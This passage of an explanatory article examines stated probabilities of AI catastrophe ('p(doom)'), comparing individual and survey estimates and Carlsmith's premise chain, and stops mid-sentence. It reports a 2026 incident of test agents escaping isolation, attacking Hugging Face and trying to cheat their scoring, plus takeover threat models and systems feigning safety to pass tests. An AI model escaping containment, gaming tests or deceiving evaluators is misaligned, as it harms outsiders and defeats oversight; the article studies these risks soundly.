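# Stated probabilities of AI catastrophe: why they differ and how they shape forecasts

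## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe claims

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI researchers, company executives, forecasters and journalists quote such figures, and the public ones range from under 0.01% to over 99%. They differ partly because people disagree about AI, and partly because people use the same term for the probabilities of different events, over different periods and under different assumptions.

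The earliest known use of the term "p(doom)" is a comment that Tim Tyler, a programmer, left in May 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion forum for people interested in reasoning and the long-run risks of technology. Tyler, a sceptic, was writing about the end of the world from any cause, not just AI. He wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested that doom sells. For more than a decade the term remained shorthand among LessWrong readers and AI researchers. It reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 and two prominent computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn the public about AI.

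### A degree of belief

A person's p(doom) is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly they believe something on a scale from 0 to 100%. It can't be worked out by counting past cases, because humanity has never gone extinct. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer for newcomers, compares it to a sports fan's belief that a team has a 20% chance of winning, even if the two sides have never met. A fan who believes this should be willing to risk $4 to win $1 by betting that the team will lose. Over many such bets, she would break even, winning $1 four times in five and losing $4 once in five.

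People often make such judgements in ordinary life. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* borrows an example from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, in which a surgeon gave the first heart transplant patient a 70% chance of survival. There had been no earlier transplants, so the 70% expressed the surgeon's confidence rather than a survival rate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, epistemologists model a person's opinions as a set of such probabilities, and learning as revising them. A person's p(doom) should therefore change with new evidence and be consistent with their other beliefs. For example, they can't coherently think extinction more likely than "extinction or something else just as permanent".

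Numbers also reveal differences that are unclear in words. When an interviewer asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her p(doom), she called herself an optimist. The interviewer asked whether that meant zero, and she said it was more like 15%.

Bets are the usual way to measure a subjective probability, but they do not work for extinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* make the general point that a bet cannot reveal anyone's belief about an event that nobody can verify. The winner of a bet on doom could also never collect. A LessWrong post, *How to define p doom and why it matters*, concludes that someone making a purely financial decision should therefore treat p(doom) as zero, whatever they believe. Forecasting contests have a similar weakness, because people can read the scores only if extinction has not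 happened, and in that case a contestant who always answered 0% will have done very well.

The post's remedy is a thought experiment in which a genie offers to replace the real future with one spin of a wheel. The wheel dooms the world with probability *p* and otherwise saves it. A person's p(doom) is the value of *p* at which they would switch from accepting the spin to refusing it. Someone whose p(doom) is 50%, for example, should accept at *p* = 49% and refuse at 51%.

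This works only if the wheel's two outcomes are as bad and as good as the futures she has in mind. Suppose her p(doom) is 25%, mostly from futures in which humans survive but have no control over what happens. She might sensibly refuse a wheel with a 20% chance of killing everyone. So the genie has to define doom before anyone can answer him.

### Conditional probabilities and averages

A conditional probability is the chance of one event assuming that another happens. One person might give a 60% chance to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do nearly all the work people do, arriving by 2050, and a 20% chance to catastrophe if it does. Ignoring any catastrophe without AGI, her unconditional probability is 0.60 × 0.20 = 12%. A second person might think AGI by 2050 only 15% likely but catastrophe 80% likely if it comes. He also arrives at 12%, although he disagrees with her about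 both probabilities. A commenter on Isaac King's essay *Stop talking about p doom* therefore proposed replacing p(doom) with separate figures, one for AGI and one for doom given AGI.

Surveys also have to summarise many people's answers. If five people answer 1%, 4%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the median, or middle answer, is 10%. The mean, or the sum divided by five, is 25%, because the 90% answer pulls it up. A percentile marks a position in the ranked answers, and the median is the 50th percentile. If 90 out of 100 people answer 30% or less, the 90th percentile is 30%.

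Percentiles can also describe one person's uncertainty. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, put his 10th percentile for the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field) at 2027 and his 90th at 2195. In other words, he saw a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2195 or never. The spread of many people's median dates instead measures how much they disagree, and it can be narrow even when each of them is very unsure.

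### Outcome, condition and deadline

Every estimate of AI catastrophe has three parts: what happens, on what assumption, and by when. Speakers often state only the percentage.

The meaning of a stated probability depends most on which outcome it covers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" for harms that reach roughly 10% of the world's population but allow recovery, and "existential" for those from which humanity could never recover its full potential. Existential outcomes include extinction, permanent disempowerment (humanity's lasting loss of control over its future, with or without mass death) and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Forecasting surveys often ask instead about a global catastrophe in which more than 10% of living people die within five years. That definition includes a pandemic that kills a billion people in that time, which would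 not be existential if the survivors could rebuild, but it excludes an existential outcome in which machines take power permanently without any deaths.

Philosophers have not settled on a definition of existential catastrophe either. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether the definition should depend on how things turn out or on humanity's prospects at the time, and whether a loss of prospects means lost potential or lost expected value. The choice can determine whether an outcome counts as a catastrophe. For example, an AI government that ran the world well but that humans could never dismiss would end humanity's potential to govern itself, yet might reduce expected value only slightly.

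Ordinary usage is also divided. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The sample is too small and self-selected to represent wider opinion. Still, someone who excludes disempowerment will report a lower p(doom) than someone with the same expectations who includes it.

Conditions usually refer to a level of AI, and these levels are loosely defined. A strict definition of AGI requires machines that could do more than 90% of today's jobs, including manual ones, while a looser definition covers only work that people do at a computer. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, though some authors require the full automation of labour.

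People disagree about how long superintelligence would take to follow AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* presents the case that the gap would be short, because in many fields AI went from below a child's level to an expert's within a few years, and the remaining distance to beyond the top geniuses is smaller. In chess and Go, AI went from first beating professionals to beating every human in only a few years. Shortages of computing power or limits in present methods could lengthen the gap. Someone who fears only superintelligence will give a lower probability of catastrophe in the decade after AGI if she expects a longer gap.

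Estimates can also be conditional on what people do about the danger. The scientist Michael Nielsen objects that people in the AI industry treat p(doom) as if their own choices could not alter it. An unconditional estimate should already include a guess about those choices, so it can be much lower than an estimate that assumes nobody intervenes.

People who state a probability of catastrophe often omit the deadline, although it is the easiest part of the claim to supply. King, whose objections AISafety.info summarises, notes that some people count only disasters before a date such as 2040. The same belief can give very different probabilities for different deadlines. For example, a person who saw a steady 1% chance of catastrophe in each year after 2026 would put the total at about 13% by 2040 and about 52% by 2100.

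### One outlook, several numbers

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote in 2026 that he saw about a 35% chance of AI takeover within the next ten years, meaning that AI systems gain control over human affairs against human wishes. He added that takeover is the main reason he expects mass deaths in the coming decade, and that he mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would follow it. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people now living, in expectation, and would have about a 25% chance of leading to human extinction.

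Combining the two sets of figures gives the following.

| Outcome | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover within ten years | stated directly | 35% |
| Takeover within ten years that leads to extinction | 0.35 × 0.25 | 8.75% |
| Takeover within ten years that does not lead to extinction | 0.35 × 0.75 | 26.25% |
| Expected share of living people killed by such a takeover | 0.35 × 0.50 | 17.5% |

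Someone with exactly this outlook who was asked for a p(doom) could honestly answer "about 9%" if the questioner meant extinction, or "35%" if the questioner meant loss of control. The 17.5% is instead the chance that a randomly chosen living person dies this way, averaged over futures in which everyone, some people or nobody dies. With eight billion people alive, it corresponds to 1.4 billion expected deaths.

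The two estimates cover different periods, which the table doesn't show. Shlegeris's ten years apply to the takeover. Greenblatt counts extinction if the takeover causes it within 300 years. He imagines most of the deaths happening within a few years, but says full extinction might take considerably longer. The 8.75% is therefore the chance that a takeover begins within ten years and causes extinction within the following 300. The chance of extinction by 2036 is lower on the same assumptions. The figure also excludes takeovers that begin after the ten years.

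Greenblatt's definitions also affect what his estimates cover. He counts people as dead if an AI alters them without their consent so thoroughly that they are in effect someone else, and he excludes takeovers in which AIs gain power through trades with humans that the AIs largely honour.

Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction depends on whether AIs with full control would have any motive to spare humans. AIs with no interest in humans would kill everyone as a by-product of industrial expansion. Sparing humans would probably take less than a billionth of the resources eventually within the AIs' reach, so even a very weak motive could be enough. Greenblatt thinks some such motive is about 85% likely and allows a 20% chance that it fails anyway, for instance because rival AIs are racing one another. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that humans survive the expansion because of weak motives alone.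 After allowing for stronger motives and other ways to survive, he puts extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. Adding the chance that AIs actively want people dead, or kill everyone during the takeover itself, brings the total to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of people killed is just over half (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35).

One reader of Redwood Research's notes accepted the form of this argument but put the chance that the AIs would care even slightly at no more than 10–15%. If indifferent AIs would kill everyone, as Greenblatt assumes, at least 85–90% of takeovers would end in extinction. Keeping Shlegeris's 35% chance of takeover, the chance of a takeover that ends in extinction rises from about 9% to at least 30%. Greenblatt does not think such disagreements should change what people do, because a takeover that spared everyone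 would still leave humanity without power over its future.

### Christiano's separate figures

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had published a set of figures of this kind in April 2023, after people misread a few numbers he had quoted on a podcast. He gave three main probabilities:

- 22% for an AI takeover. Of this, 15 points are for systems that humans build and 7 for still smarter systems that those AIs build later.
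- 20% for the death of most humans within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11 points, and other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism, for 9.
- 46% for humanity having irreversibly damaged its future within the same ten years. Christiano added the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for deaths from other causes, and 15 for further failures such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

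His totals overlap, so adding them would count some outcomes twice. Dividing them shows that most humans die within the ten years in about half of his takeover cases (11 of 22), and in at most 43% of the cases in which humanity ruins its future (20 of 46).

Press reports picked out individual figures from this range. Futurism quoted him in 2023 as seeing a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead, while a newspaper headline of 3 May that year gave his estimate as a 50% chance of "doom". The two reports need not contradict each other, because the 10–20% is close to the 11% on his own list for takeover with mass death, and the 50% is close to the 46% for a ruined future.

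Christiano asked readers not to take the precision of his numbers seriously. He said they had "0.5 significant figures" and that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after without having learned anything. Only the 15% estimate had much to do with his job, and he advised against deferring even to that.

Christiano's figures assume that people try to prevent the worst outcomes. With no effort at all to avoid takeover, he put the chance that human-built systems take over at about 50% instead of 15%. A reader had offered 95% or more. The gap partly reflected disagreement over how dangerous AI is, but the reader had also assumed that society does try and that its measures turn out to be inadequate. Catastrophe is much closer to certain if every safeguard is assumed to fail. Christiano doubted that "no effort" described a fully coherent situation, since AI companies would have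 their own reasons to keep control of their products even if no government asked them to.

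## What individuals and surveys have said

Individuals usually give their estimates of AI catastrophe in interviews or posts, in their own words. Surveys ask many people the same question, so their results are easier to compare. Since 2016, the median answer from AI researchers has been 5% or 10%, depending on the year and the question. Among people who work on existential risk, the median was 25% in February 2026.

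### Well-known individual estimates

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put his p(doom) at 99.99%, one of the highest stated figures. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists his estimate alongside those of the entrepreneur Elon Musk, at about 20%, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, at 10–25%. The article gives no deadline or definition of doom for Yampolskiy's or Musk's figure.

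In 2025 Amodei told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*). That could include disasters that most people survive, so his 25% and Musk's 20% do not show that Amodei is more worried about extinction than Musk.

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and the founder of AMI Labs, considers any probability given for AI catastrophe a wild guess, but he has called doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Readers can turn this comparison into a probability only if they already have a figure for nuclear war. A reader who put a nuclear holocaust at 1%, for example, would take LeCun to mean something well below 1%.

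Geoffrey Hinton has given several of these figures but is just as sceptical about their precision. Axios reports his estimate of 10–20% and his remark to CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess" from gut feeling. In September 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

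Hinton's 10% has a ten-year deadline and his earlier range of 10–20% had none, so the newer figure is not necessarily a retreat. If the risk stayed at 10% per decade, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be about 54%. Hinton has not said that it would stay steady, and it might fall once people learned to control such systems, but 10% within a decade is compatible with a much higher figure for the century. He also seems to have been judging a number that was already in the news that week, so his answer is weak evidence of an independent estimate.

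Yoshua Bengio's warnings in the same article contain no percentage. He explained in a TED talk that his concern had grown because AI's abilities had arrived faster than researchers expected, and what they had thought was decades or centuries away might take only a few years. He is concerned about future systems. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, concluded that today's AI could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios.

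Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, declines to give a percentage. With Nate Soares, the institute's president, he wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. This claim is conditional, so someone who expected governments to stop anyone from building such a system could accept it and still think extinction unlikely. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports that Soares goes further and thinks the death of every human is the most likely outcome.

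Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety engineering at OpenAI and is now the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, told Scripps News that such claims aren't scientific unless someone can prove or disprove them. Her objection is hard to answer for forecasts of extinction, since nobody would be left to check them. It has less force against forecasts of the steps leading to extinction, because people can observe, for instance, whether AI agents break out of a test environment and attack outsiders.

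### Statements since the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test scored them so that they could cheat, according to an outside investigation summarised in a Czech news report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

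On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%.

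Press coverage sometimes confused the two statements. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's deadline correctly in the body, but the summary at the top gives Anthropic researchers' estimate as more than 10% for "this decade". A reader could easily take that to mean by 2030, which would combine Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% risk over ten years implies only about a 4% risk by the end of 2030.

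Several other researchers at AI companies, or recently departed from them, gave figures around the same time:

- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and called that an absurdly high number.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put extinction at about 50% and compared it to a coin toss. He named no deadline in the statement that *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites.
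- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put extinction at 70% within three years, on the assumption that there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Williams's 70% implies a yearly risk of about 33%, against roughly 1% for someone who holds Hubinger's minimum of 10% over ten years. Part of that gap exists because Williams's figure assumes no regulation or slowdown. If he thought either was 50% likely and would cut the risk to 10%, his unconditional figure would be 40% (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.10). The 70% also deserves less weight than a figure in the speaker's own words, because a news outlet reported it and a paper then repeated it.

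Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, interviewed Nanda and Irving as part of a series. Palisade acknowledges that its interviewees are not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, and safety team members are over-represented.

Professional interests could push public estimates in either direction. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express more fear in private, which would make the published numbers too low. Axios notes that others suspected Anthropic of using fear as marketing, because Hubinger's post appeared weeks before an expected share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion. If so, the published numbers would be too high. Neither claim explains why people with no stake in an AI company also give figures of 10% or more.

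The incidents brought these estimates to a much larger audience but may not have changed many of them. Hubinger's figure, for example, falls within the range of estimates that Hinton, Musk and Amodei had already publicized.

Paul Christiano's stated view has changed most clearly. In April 2023 he put the chance of AI takeover at 22%. In September 2026, the week he joined OpenAI's board, he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). He was concerned that AI might enter a rapid cycle of improving itself. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die.

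Christiano gave no new percentage with this statement, but "I expect" normally means a probability above 50%. In 2023 he thought that systems built by humans would take over in only about half of cases, even if nobody tried to prevent it. The two statements rest on different assumptions, but the later one sounds more pessimistic.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys on this question. It analysed answers from 352 people who had published at leading AI conferences in its 2016 survey, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It kept the 2022 questions as close to those of 2016 as was practical, according to *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022). In 2023 it widened the pool from two publication venues to six.

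AI Impacts writes individually to every author whose address it can find. In its 2023 invitation, it described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It also paid participants so that the answers would not come mainly from people who already cared about the subject. About 15% of the people it contacted that year responded.

One of the two types of question about catastrophe asks people to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans), from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 the median was 5% for "extremely bad" and 20% for "extremely good". The five medians add up to 80% rather than 100% because AI Impacts calculated each one separately.

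The other type asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives its three versions:

- the probability that future AI advances cause this outcome, with no deadline;
- the probability that they cause it within the next 100 years;
- the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it.

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one version of its question about AI catastrophe. In 2023, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version. The general version, which set no deadline, had a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%, because a minority of respondents gave much higher estimates.

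In September 2026 AI Impacts published the results of the survey it carried out in December 2024. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%, before removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey.

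The doubling of the median probably exaggerates the change. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. If two or three in every hundred had chosen 5% instead of 10%, the median would have been below 10%. The mean rose only slightly, which also suggests a modest shift in opinion. The shift happened well before the agent incidents of 2026, so they can't have caused it.

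Researchers' expectations about timing have moved further. In 2016 their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. By 2023 that date was 2047, and in the 2024 survey it was 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, the answer was 2098. Given a 56-year gap between answers to such closely related questions, respondents are unlikely to have precise probabilities of catastrophe in mind.

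Researchers also disagree widely. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that in the 2024 survey a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. He argues that outsiders can usually rely on experts when they agree, but that these experts don't agree. AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts are unreliable but thinks they still count as evidence. People had often claimed that nobody working in AI was worried, and a median of 5% or 10% shows that this is false, even if the true risk is quite different.

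It is also unclear how much of the probability respondents assigned to extinction. AI Impacts suspects the share is low, because some respondents wrote about other kinds of disaster in their comments. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find people to survey.

Researchers can take catastrophe seriously without ranking it as their main concern. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

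Respondents in 2024 were also divided about how fast AI should develop. Of these, 34% said faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 29% said the current pace and 34% said slower progress. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The events of that summer may explain the change, but much of it could also come from differences in the question and the sample.

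### People who work on existential risk

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the study of existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". They published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them. The median was 25%, the mean 34% and the range 5% to 95%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

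Some respondents explained which outcomes they had counted. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even without humans as they exist today.

Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher probabilities of catastrophe, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Differences in expected dates account for only about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates (0.25² ≈ 0.06).

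The high median is unsurprising because the organisers had invited people who already worked on these risks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports even higher figures from people who chose to attend a public event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, and their mean was 50.5%. The event's organisers adapted their question from the AI Impacts survey but asked about "unimpeded" AI development, which may have raised the answers further.

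The table lists the figures that come closest to measuring the same thing. One is from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts debated catastrophic risks with superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* puts the tournament's figure for extinction from AI this century at about 3%.

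| Who | Outcome | Deadline and condition | Date of estimate | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | Doom, undefined | None stated | Not stated | 99.99% |
| Elon Musk | Doom, undefined | None stated | Not stated | About 20% |
| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | 2025 | 25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | September 2026 | 10% |
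| Evan Hubinger | Extinction | Within a decade | September 2026 | Over 10% |
| Neel Nanda | Extinction | None stated | 2026 | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Extinction | None stated | 2026 | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | September 2026 | 70% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | No deadline, given high-level machine intelligence | 2016 | Median 5% |
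| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Varies with the version of the question | 2022 | Median 5% or 10% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No deadline | 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No deadline | December 2024 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Summit on Existential Security attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | February 2026 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
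| XPT experts | Extinction | This century | 2022 | About 3% |

The gap between the Summit attendees and the AI researchers is wider than it looks because they answered questions with different deadlines. The Summit's question covered only catastrophes before 2100, while the AI Impacts question had no deadline. People with identical beliefs should therefore give a lower number to the Summit's question, but the attendees' median was two and a half times the researchers'. Hubinger's 10% is also further from the typical researcher's 10% than the matching numbers suggest, because he counted only extinction in the next ten years.

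### Catastrophes on a smaller scale

In late 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about AI risks. The survey had three rounds and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a probability above 10% of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if business continues as usual.

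The Delphi study uses "catastrophe" for events much smaller than those p(doom) refers to. It counts any event that causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, even if nobody dies. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, asked in late spring 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. With about 8.3 billion people alive, that is at least 830 million deaths, or 830 times the Delphi study's death threshold.

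The 18 probabilities can't just be added up either. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). But many of the risks overlap. False information, for example, could contribute to a loss of shared reality, so one disaster might count under several headings. The combined probability could therefore be much lower than 85%, though it can't be lower than the probability of the most likely risk.

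IDM reports that the experts also expected cost-effective precautions to reduce every risk, but to leave five above 10% and all 24 above 5%. The five were dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Several of these could do enormous damage without threatening humanity's survival, so the study provides little evidence about whether Hubinger's 10% is too high or too low.

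### Public opinion

In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News on how likely AI was to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought this was somewhat or very likely, and that 63% thought the same about AI becoming too advanced for humans to control.

The 53% is a share of people, not a probability of doom, and it is hard to convert into one because the question had no deadline and respondents answered in words. If everyone who chose "somewhat likely" meant more than 50%, the median American's p(doom) would be above 50%, at least five times the AI researchers' median. Some may have meant only that the danger was real enough to worry about, though. Of the respondents who had used chatbots, 85% also called them at least somewhat helpful.

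In 2025 the Pew Research Center also found the public more pessimistic than experts, in a poll that did not mention extinction. According to Portfolio, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The public's greater pessimism does not seem to come from expecting faster progress. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, members of the public predicted less AI progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts.

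## Building an estimate from a chain of smaller ones

Most people who state a p(doom) give only the final number, but a few also publish how they reached it. They list the steps that would have to happen before a catastrophe, estimate the probability of each step assuming all the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these conditional probabilities.

Small differences in the probability of each step lead to large differences in the overall estimate. Six steps at 90% each give an overall probability of 53% (0.9⁶). At 80% each it is 26%, at 70% it is 12%, and at 60% it is under 5%. Two people could both call every step "likely", one meaning 90% and the other 60%, and reach estimates that differ by a factor of eleven.

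### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Joseph Carlsmith, who worked on existential risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people.

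His argument has six premises, all with a deadline of 2070. The last column of the table shows what the final probability would be if that row's premise were certain and the other premises kept their probabilities.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far | Total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
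| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
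| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The total is most sensitive to premises 3 and 5, because they have the lowest probabilities. Raising either from 40% to 50% would add 1.3 percentage points, while raising premise 1 by ten points would add 0.8.

Carlsmith found premise 3 hard to judge. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and he thought training and testing might achieve that. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be safer than it is, though only if it cared about being deployed and nobody noticed the deception.

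On premise 5, he pointed out that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so the world could suffer that much damage and still recover control. He also thought that a world where AI systems had already done this much harm would be in serious trouble.

Carlsmith said he might add a percentage point or two to his estimate for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

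In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. His note gives no reasons, and the health economist Alex Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), could find no published account of which premises had changed. Any of several changes could account for the increase. Premise 3 could have doubled from 40% to 80%, or each of the first five premises could have risen by about 15% of its value, for example from 65% to 75% and from 40% to 46%.

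### Why long chains can give totals that are too low

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the misuse of such chains the "multiple-stage fallacy". Part of his concern is that people may fail to update on the earlier steps having happened. Multiplying is correct even when the steps are related, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. People find this hard to imagine and tend to judge each step as if it stood alone.

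Multiplying the probabilities of the steps as if they were independent can produce a large error. Suppose there are six steps and two equally likely kinds of world. In a careless world each step has a 90% chance of happening, and in a careful world each has a 30% chance. Each step taken alone is 60% likely, and multiplying 60% by itself for six steps gives a total under 5%. The right answer is 27%, the average of 53% in the careless world and less than 0.1% in the careful one. A chain also gives 27% if the probability of each step assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Those probabilities are 60%, 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%, and they rise because each step that happens is evidence that the world is careless.

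People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. If the right figure for each of six steps is 95%, the product is 74%, but someone who never goes above 80% can reach at most 26%. Each extra step lowers the result, and the number of steps is partly a choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which covers similar ground to Carlsmith's report, includes a separate claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. The economists Growiec and Prettner use a formula with only four steps.

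Carlsmith tried to check for this bias by reducing his argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and the product was again about 5%. He also rewrote the premises as statements that things would go well, and got a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. Neither check is strong evidence, since he already knew the result from the six premises and deliberately kept his answers consistent.

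A chain also leaves out other routes to disaster. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that premise 2 requires. Carlsmith therefore accepts that his total is a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070. Still, he would worry much less if he learned that one of his premises was false.

He defends the method by arguing that the alternatives also have problems. A person who guesses the total probability directly may overlook how many things have to happen first, and some events do have many preconditions. The objection is a reason to suspect that an estimate built from a long chain is too low, but it can't show by how much.

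### Soares's list of things that must go right

Nate Soares thinks that survival is the outcome with many preconditions. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI at over 90% within the lifetimes of people now alive. He divides what has to go right into three groups:

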